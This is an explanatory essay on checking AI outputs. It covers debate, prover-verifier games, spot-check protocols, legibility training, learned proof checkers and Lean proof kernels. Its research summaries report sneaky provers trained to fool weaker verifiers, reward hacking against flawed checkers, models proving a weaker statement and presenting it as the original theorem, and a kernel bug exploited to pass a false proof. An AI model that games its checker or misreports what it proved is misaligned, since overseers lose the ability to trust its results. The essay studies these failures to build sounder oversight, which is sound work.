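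Much of the 11% gain may come from comparing against a badly trained lone verifier. The training method made this verifier reject almost everything, because it started out biased toward rejecting and then learned only from its own correct guesses. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, it became much more accurate, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little on average.

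They also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. This count matters more to someone making a single decision. These are the dangerous errors, because asking again would not expose them. Under the original training, most of the protocols had significantly fewer such cases than the verifier alone, and the two-prover version had the fewest. With the corrected training, the count fell for every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

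The theorem doesn't cover any of these trained verifiers, because it concerns equilibria over worst cases, and the experiments used simpler training methods that don't aim for them directly. In a conference presentation, Hammond and Adam-Day said that training algorithms still needed much improvement. They also point out that, as an awkward side effect, the approach trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

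### Debate

In the table, one prover that answers questions is as strong as two debaters, but this assumes that the verifier has a complete mathematical description of the problem. A second debater may still help with the many questions that lack one. For example, whether a contract is sound depends on a lawyer's judgment of its clauses, which nobody can write out as a formula.

Complexity theorists model such a judgment as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but can't be opened. The classic single-prover protocols for PSPACE stop working when the computation consults an oracle, but debate still works. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two provers defend opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins.

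*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater submits a large program. The other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a standard library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different. The judge only has to look up which version is installed. Each reply narrows the dispute, so if every claim splits into ten smaller ones, three rounds reduce a claim that depends on 1,000 judgments to one.

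This works only if an honest debater can find the false step. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard pieces, one of which is wrong, without either side knowing which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but has to challenge a particular piece, and with 1,000 pieces and no clue, the chance of picking the false one is 1 in 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and note that it arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments. An earlier protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge, but this loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

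In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol, the prover splits the claim into pieces, and the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to give a probability that each piece is true. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that piece. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that any probability is off, and the estimator wins. They proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

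The protocol also rejects some sound arguments. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be true. If the estimator lowers each step from 100% to 99.9%, the conclusion falls from certain to 37%. The protocol rejects such an argument even if every step is correct, because it can't distinguish the argument from an obfuscated one. This limitation is reasonable when the steps are human judgments, since people are rarely right 99.9% of the time. Stability is hard to define correctly, and a mistake in the definition invalidated the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

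Practical results so far are mixed. In trials that Hammond and Adam-Day review, language models acting as judges did better after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but little better than when judging alone. In their own experiment, the verifier learned to reject programs too often, apparently because a debater arguing that a program is wrong needs to point to only one bug, while the opponent has to defend every line.

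### Spot checks in place of an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to debate's assumptions that the two debaters have equal ability, that both have proper incentives to debate, and that one is truthful. They ask whether a single prover could be enough even when the answer depends on human judgment.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation that queries an oracle. To see why, suppose a computation makes 10,000 oracle queries with unpredictable answers and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is even. One false answer reverses the output, so the verifier must check every answer, which means redoing the work.

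The way out is to restrict the computation. Chen and colleagues call it *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For a computation that is 1% robust and asks 10,000 questions, any 100 answers could be wrong without affecting the result. The simplest of their protocols for this case has three steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint commits the prover, who can later reveal any single entry but can't alter one unnoticed.
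2. The prover gives a short proof that the record behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed output, if its answers are correct.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the human expert. One wrong answer is enough for rejection.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), or about 13.5%. If fewer are false, robustness means the output is still right. At 1% robustness the expert answers 200 questions, and about 700 would bring the chance of a miss below 1 in 1,000. These numbers are the same whether the full computation involves 10,000 questions or ten million.

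The fingerprint and the short proof are secure only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against any prover, but these need more rounds. They also need more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers, roughly in proportion to d/ε if the questions form d layers. For oracles with a special algebraic structure, a single question is enough and the computation need not be robust. A database can be put into that form, but there is no reason to think a lawyer's judgment can.

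It is an open question how many real decisions are robust, and the paper's leading example is a hard case. Chen and colleagues describe a long contract in which every passage must be correct. In a contract of 1,000 clauses, one bad clause changes the right answer, and a random sample of 200 clauses would miss it four times in five. They suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This protects against careless readers, but it doesn't make a decision robust when every clause must pass. However many people read each clause, only about half of one clause's readings have to be wrong to produce a false majority on it, and those are about one in 2,000 of all the readings. The verifier would then need about 4,000 checks, which is more work than reading the contract once.

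Robustness suits conclusions that rest on many judgments together, such as whether most of an applicant's references are favourable, as long as the result isn't close to the threshold. It excludes much the same arguments as stability does in debate. Stability tolerates small errors in every judgment, and robustness tolerates a few judgments being completely wrong, but neither helps with a conclusion that fails if a single step fails.

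Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in experiments. They also assume that the verifier has a description of the whole computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and lacks only the time to carry out the computation. They leave open what to do when nobody can write such a description.

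## Training language models to write checkable solutions

People check solutions written in plain English every day, though nobody can write out a complete rule for doing so. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a language model can make its solutions harder to check. They further trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which had already learned from human-written derivations, on school mathematics and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, it began working each problem in several different ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible.

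In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without paper or a calculator. The model's solutions took longer to judge after this training than before it, and people made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy dropped most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

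The trial involved 75 paid judges and 15,983 judgments, so the effect is unlikely to be noise. The scoring was a little crude, though, because the judges had to assess the whole solution but the researchers counted it as correct if its final number was right. A judge who noticed a bad step in a solution with the right final number may have lost a point.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover-verifier game to keep solutions legible, meaning that people can judge them correctly in limited time. The verifier is a much smaller language model than the prover, and it reads a problem and a solution and scores the solution. The prover is instructed to take either a helpful or a sneaky role. It is rewarded most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role.

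In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. If a correct solution gets the score V₊ and an incorrect one gets V₋, the main part of the verifier's loss is −log σ(V₊ − V₋), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the correct solution scores 2 higher. The researchers then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against it.

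In the first round, the verifier has seen only the original model's unintended mistakes, and the sneaky prover soon finds a trick that fools it. Both models restart from their original weights in the next round, but the verifier's training data now includes solutions from earlier provers. The verifier learns to reject the old trick, so the prover has to find another.

The prover's reward for a solution depends on how it compares with others the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be the solution's score minus the average score of that batch.

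- If V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky), the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

Under this rule, a helpful prover can lose less for a slightly convincing mistake than for a correct solution that fails to convince. That breaks an assumption of Kirchner and colleagues' equilibrium theorem, which requires every solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. They used the rule because it worked better than one that met the assumption. When they gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit its role, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different writing styles, and they suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. Under the rule they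 kept, a tiny classifier could tell which role had written a solution in the first round, but by the last round it could do little better than guess.

### What the training did for the verifier and for people

To test each verifier, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers against it, using three different rewards. Fooling the verifier generally took longer in later rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of the attacks could still fool a verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round 4.

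The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With only a ten-thousandth of the prover's power, training became unstable, and one solution answered a question about a father's age by saying that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this happened because a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

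Over successive rounds, the human judges also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than that model. This is surprising because the prover had learned only to convince a small model, without any training on human judgments of clarity.

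The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from round 1 correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. One from round 3 multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna's age, then 5 by 15 to get 75 for her father's. Its arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

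The judges' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but this was in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged the solutions, with a minute for each, and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the trend. In the main trial, the wrong solutions came only from provers trained to give correct ones. The evidence that training makes solutions easier for people to judge is therefore much stronger for honest mistakes than for deliberate deception. If the pilot result is real, it is a bad sign for anyone judging an untrustworthy prover's solutions, because people, unlike the verifier, aren't trained on each new trick.

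Kirchner and colleagues also define soundness more narrowly than complexity theorists do. Their verifier only has to withstand provers from the same model family as the helpful prover. This is reasonable for a company checking its own model, but it gives no assurance to a user who receives a solution from an unknown system.

### The legibility tax

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be easy to check as well as correct. Kirchner and colleagues trained one model for checkability, which got about 60% of problems right, and another only for correct answers, which got about 80% right. According to OpenAI, the checkable model improved half as much as the one trained only for correctness.

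One possible cause is that the model used the same written reasoning both to find the answer and to convince the verifier, and wording that helps with one may not help with the other. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and another turn the result into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then trained a translator to rewrite each of the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier would accept, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, argues for wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

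| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but the comparison with the older method probably overstates its advantage. Kim and Lee's version of that method kept only about a quarter of the solver's improvement over the original model, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. They also used old, small models, with Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as solver and translator and Alibaba's Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as verifier.

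Kim and Lee themselves offer another explanation for the tax. In their version of the older method, the prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator could draw on the solver's work. An ordinary prover might do just as well if it could reason before writing.

The 56.9% is also only the share of answers that were right. On the other 43% or so of these problems, the translator's job would be to make a convincing case for the solver's wrong answer, and the user would depend on the verifier to reject it.

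Kim and Lee did no tests with people. They observed that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but shorter reasoning isn't necessarily easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off the written reasoning of 12 openly available models at many points. They gave the fragments to two small models and recorded how often those models finished the problem correctly. Reasoning from Magistral Small, one of the most concise of the 12, helped the small models least, while reasoning from OpenReasoning-32B, which wrote the most, helped them second most.

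Results on this measure also give a more recent view of the conflict between accuracy and legibility. Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39, so more accurate models tended to be less helpful, but there were clear exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both among the four most accurate, ranked first and third. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so their scores measure how well correct reasoning helps a weaker reader, not whether that reader would notice a mistake. In a separate test, the scores partly predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but they were less useful where the reasoning depended on facts.

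### Legibility and explanation

Kirchner and colleagues call legibility and explainability complementary because a system can have either without the other. For example, an answer can be checkable without a faithful account of how the model reached it. They add that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

Kim and Lee's translator, like the search program added to the maze network, can give a justification for the solver's answer that is completely different from how the solver found it. They call the translator "faithful" only in the sense that its final answer matches the solver's.

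The sneaky prover complicates the claim that an answer's correctness matters more than how it was produced. By the last round, its solutions looked much like the helpful prover's, so a reader with only the text would have to find the flaw. Someone who knew that the model had been told to deceive would distrust the solution immediately. When a check is unreliable, knowing how an answer was produced is one of the few other ways to judge whether it is correct, so the two considerations are harder to rank than Kirchner and colleagues suggest.

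The two goals can also conflict if one text has to serve both. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model to write convincing working notes may encourage it to hide its intentions. This is another reason to use a separate translator, which leaves the notes alone, although the notes may not have been an accurate record to begin with.

### Checkers for whole proofs and single steps

A program can check the answer to a grade-school math problem against an answer key, but a proof has to be right at every step, and a model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its flaws and score it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs for training, and the verifier's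 reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's.

The verifier could still earn this reward in full if it gave a bad proof the right score but invented the flaws. The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed just as accurate. Because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from this same meta-verifier, part of the rise may reflect learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than better identification of flaws.

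Shao and colleagues then trained a proof generator to write a proof and assess it honestly. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A generator that wrote a worthless proof earned 0.24 if it correctly described what was wrong with it, but nothing if it rated the proof perfect. This addressed the generator's earlier tendency to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

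For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the system's own checks. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

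In this final setup, one model both wrote and checked the proofs, so the verifier was no weaker than the prover, and there was no independent reason to trust it more. Kirchner and colleagues had found that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. DeepSeek's researchers kept retraining their verifier on new proofs that were difficult to check. In the last two rounds, repeated machine checks supplied all the labels for these proofs. They report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

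Several systems from 2026 divide the work of checking. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, found that a single checker repeatedly missed critical mistakes when it was responsible for the problem statement, the citations, the logic and every step. In OSVerify, a checker described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one agent flags possible errors and another confirms them. Google's Aletheia uses a generator, a verifier and a reviser in a loop. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia tackled four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help, and solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a test called FirstProof.

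Another approach is to repeat the check and accept a proof only if it passes every time. The checker in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks each proof eight times. It achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.1 out of 100, well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at very high effort. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of detecting a particular flaw. If the checks are independent, at least one of the eight will detect it 94% of the time. But if each check also has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, eight checks will reject 34% of correct proofs. Repetition also doesn't help with a mistake that the model never detects, because the same model performs all eight checks.

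Other checkers judge each step separately, which shows the reader where a proof goes wrong. Training them requires a label for every step, and labelling by hand is slow and expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets labels by pairing each proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It labels a proof correct if the Lean version passes and a second model confirms that it matches the English. The Lean check is exact, but the second model's judgment of the match may be wrong.

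### When the checker is wrong

*LeanSide* (2026) reports error rates for a system that also uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from its user studies and found 56 fully correct. The system marked 11 of these 56 as containing an error and another four as incomplete, so it rejected more than a quarter of the correct proofs. It rarely accepted a flawed one. In high-stakes decisions, rejecting a correct argument is usually better than accepting a flawed one, as long as someone can review the rejected cases.

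Checkers become less reliable when a model trains against them. In one version of their experiment, Kirchner and colleagues assigned the prover no role and rewarded it only for the verifier's score. They stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, by which point it had learned to get high scores with wrong solutions. Adding these solutions to the verifier's training data generally made it harder to exploit in the next round. Human judges showed no significant improvement with the resulting solutions, but this finding comes from the flawed pilot.

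*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a simple task that shows why this happens. A model receives six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. The correct answer is the resulting 12-digit string, but the checker checks only the last two digits. Of the 4,096 possible strings of ones and twos, 1,024 pass and only one is correct. The checker never rejects the correct answer, but the model gets the same reward for any of the other 1,023.

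A better checker reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong checker, and used a panel of other models as the reference. The weak checker agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time and the strong one 92%. In training with the weak checker, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong checker, the gap between the checker's scores and the panel's was smaller but did not disappear. Throughout training, the panel rejected some of the improvements that the strong checker had just begun to credit.

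These agreement rates are averages over answers not yet optimised to satisfy the checker. Training steers the model towards answers that the checker wrongly accepts. A hospital that measured a checker's accuracy on ordinary answers would therefore have to measure it again on answers from a model trained to satisfy that checker.

A model can also prove a different statement from the one it was given. *QED* reports that models strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, and then presented the result as a proof of the original theorem. If the proof is valid, a checker that examines only its steps will accept it, so someone also has to compare the proved statement with the original problem.

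### Work without an answer key

All of these training methods need reliable labels. Kirchner and colleagues used final answers, and DeepSeek's researchers began with expert grades. But many important judgments have no answer key, and experts may disagree about them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers rated model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Before any filtering or discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The final test therefore includes only the clearest 92 pairs of proposals, in which one researcher was very confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' ratings agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

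The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models were close to chance, including some of the strongest at practical tasks. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 scored 48% at its low reasoning setting and reached 60% only at the highest.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with the quality of the research. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs, with 69% accuracy, so Baig and colleagues think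 future models could close the gap.

The human standard has weaknesses too. Each researcher had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The labels record which proposal experienced researchers preferred, but nobody has carried out both projects to see which was better. A model trained to match these labels could learn to produce proposals that such researchers like, and the test would not measure whether the research was good.

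## Answers with proofs that a computer can check

For some questions, a programmer can write the whole checking rule in advance, so nobody has to train a checker. A model can still train against such a rule, as models did against the fallible checkers in the previous section. But if the rule is sound, only correct answers pass, so it has no weakness for the model to exploit.

### Certifying algorithms

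The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Suppose a machine claims that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and supplies three facts:

- 252 = 14 × 18
- 198 = 11 × 18
- 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

The first two facts show that 18 divides both numbers, and the third shows that no larger number does. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, and therefore their difference, 18, so it cannot be larger than 18.

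This argument holds whether the machine used Euclid's ancient method, made a lucky guess or ran a badly trained network. A wrong answer can't pass. If the machine outputs 36, the second division leaves a remainder. If it outputs 9, which does divide both numbers, it also needs whole numbers a and b for which 252a + 198b = 9, and none exist because the left side is always a multiple of 18. The rule is also complete, since suitable values of a and b exist for every pair of positive whole numbers and a small extension of Euclid's method finds them.

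A *certifying algorithm* is one that outputs a certificate with every answer. Here the certificate saves hardly any work, because Euclid's method needs only four divisions, but the user does not have to trust the program that found the answer.

On harder problems, the certificate can become too long to read. Engineers use programs called model checkers to test whether a system's design meets a formal requirement, such as always being able to return to a safe state. In the worst case, certificates for these problems are exponentially long unless every "no" answer to an NP problem has short evidence, which most theorists doubt. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) avoids the long certificate by letting the verifier query the solver. The solver records its operations, and the verifier tests the record without repeating them.

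The test turns logical formulas into polynomials. For example, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which gives the right truth value when a and b are each 0 or 1. The verifier then asks for the polynomial's value at random points, where each variable can take any of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ values instead of just 0 or 1. Suppose a dishonest prover has replaced "a or b" with "a or b but not both", which is a + b − 2ab. The two formulas agree on three of the four combinations of 0 and 1, so a spot check using only those values would usually miss the switch. But the polynomials differ by ab, which is zero only when a or b is zero, and the chance of that at a random point is less than 1 in 10¹⁸.

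In experiments that gave the prover up to 15 minutes, the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and had at most about a 1 in 4 million chance of accepting a wrong result. But the solver was on average almost six times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker. Czerner and colleagues mention the alternative of proving once that the model checker itself is correct. Its answers then need no certificates, but its developers have to repair the proof whenever they change the program.

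### Models that prove their own answers

A neural network can also learn to write certificates. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a network *self-proving* if it gives an answer and then proves to a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The paper proposes two ways to train one. In transcript learning, the network learns to imitate records of successful exchanges between an honest prover and the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it writes its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones that the verifier accepts. The second method doesn't need worked examples of good proofs, but it works only if the network already produces an accepted proof occasionally.

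Researchers tested the idea by training a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to find greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a summary of the paper, reports that the network proved 96% of its answers when the training records also included intermediate steps.

That 96% is an average, like the accuracy figures in the first section, and it could fall if a user's numbers were unlike those in training. The verifier's soundness, by contrast, holds for every input and against every model, as Amit and colleagues stress.

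A user with 1,000 pairs of numbers would therefore get about 960 proved answers and know which 40 or so lacked a proof, whereas the doctor in the first section couldn't tell which scans the system had got wrong. Some of the unproved answers may be correct, because the network can find the right divisor but get a coefficient wrong.

The weakness of the approach is that somebody has to write the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that proof systems will scale to real applications more easily if the verifier learns the protocol. Their example is programming tasks that are described partly in ordinary language and rely partly on unstated knowledge of the world. Nobody could practically write a formal *specification*, an exact statement of what has to be proved, for such tasks. A learned verifier can be used for them, but it lacks the guarantee that a written rule provides.

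### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant applies a single rule to almost any mathematical claim, not only to claims about divisors, provided that someone writes the claim and its proof in a formal language. Hales' *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

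In Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, an author states a theorem and then writes a proof, often with commands such as "simplify" or "use induction". Large, complicated parts of Lean expand these commands into a fully explicit proof, and a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks every step. Lean treats each statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, so checking a proof resembles the check that stops a programmer from passing a word to a function that takes a number. As long as the kernel works, bugs in the software that expands the commands can't cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

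Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days, in 13 million lines. No person will read 13 million lines, so readers have to base their confidence on the kernel, the axioms the proof assumes, and the statement of the theorem.

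In July 2026, Lean's kernel wrongly accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help and published by Ramana Kumar. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explains that the kernel had left out a check on one kind of definition, and that the proof exploited the gap. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

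Lean users can also check a proof with a second kernel written by someone else, on the theory that two programs are unlikely to share a bug. An outdated version of one such kernel, nanoda, also accepted the false disproof, because of an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compared relying on independent checkers to towing a spare car everywhere in case yours breaks down, then finding that the spare won't start either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

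Two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity model from OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The Collatz disproof also needed two different bugs, and the one in nanoda was already fixed in the current version. Independent checking therefore looks more useful than Paulson allowed, although people found the later kernel mistakes by searching for them, so they show only what nanoda would have stopped in use.

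### A checker with its own proof

Language models have become good at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers worried that an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still set out to build a checker that could not accept a proof of a false statement.

His first version justified each step of each check in a simpler logical system, much as a certifying algorithm justifies each answer. After several weeks it could handle a good part of Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow to be practical. He then switched to a single proof about the whole program, the alternative that Czerner and colleagues mention. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program, called con-leche, and its proof, under his close supervision.

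The theorem about con-leche shows that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that this guarantee doesn't make checking slower. Con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

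This is circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a false theorem could pass both only if the official kernel had accepted a faulty proof about con-leche and con-leche had a bug that happened to let that theorem through. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do. It doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, with a proof that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would then go unnoticed only if it existed in the compilers for both languages.

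Con-leche is an AI-written program that people can trust without reading its code, but Breitner still spent months on it and abandoned one design. Logicians had also already defined precisely what the program should do, and few programs in a hospital or a bank have such a definition.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

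The certification rests on four checks:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it.

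For the last check, the communities used an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so malicious instructions hidden in the original files could not affect it.

The only mathematics a sceptic has to read is the statement and the definitions behind it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the main line of the statement. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the even negative numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can compare that with a textbook in a minute. Sutherland also lists the axioms the proof uses. They are only Lean's three standard ones, so the author has not added a false axiom or left a gap marked with Lean's keyword for a missing proof.

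The file unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, but Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche in just over three. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic working with Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the shorter version too.

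Nobody could explain the proof nearly as quickly. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. Its second draft, two days after the announcement, was 265 pages long and derived the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions without fully proving any of them. The Lean proof establishes these assumptions, but a reader who wanted to understand why they are true would have had to look in the code. The reasons were all public but hard to find because the proof was so long, whereas in a zero-knowledge proof the prover hides them deliberately.

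Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this direction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would spend years simplifying the solution until students could learn it. The medallists fear that producing "true/false" verdicts ever faster could damage the process that turns results into ideas.

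Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He says it may take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output, as it already does with some human proofs.

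Both sides accept that a checked proof is correct, but they disagree about what else mathematicians should want from it. The medallists' complaint has little force for someone who only has to act on the result. For example, one standard test for prime numbers is certain to be right only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so a programmer can now rely on the test without understanding the proof. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem has gained much less.

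### A valid proof of the wrong statement

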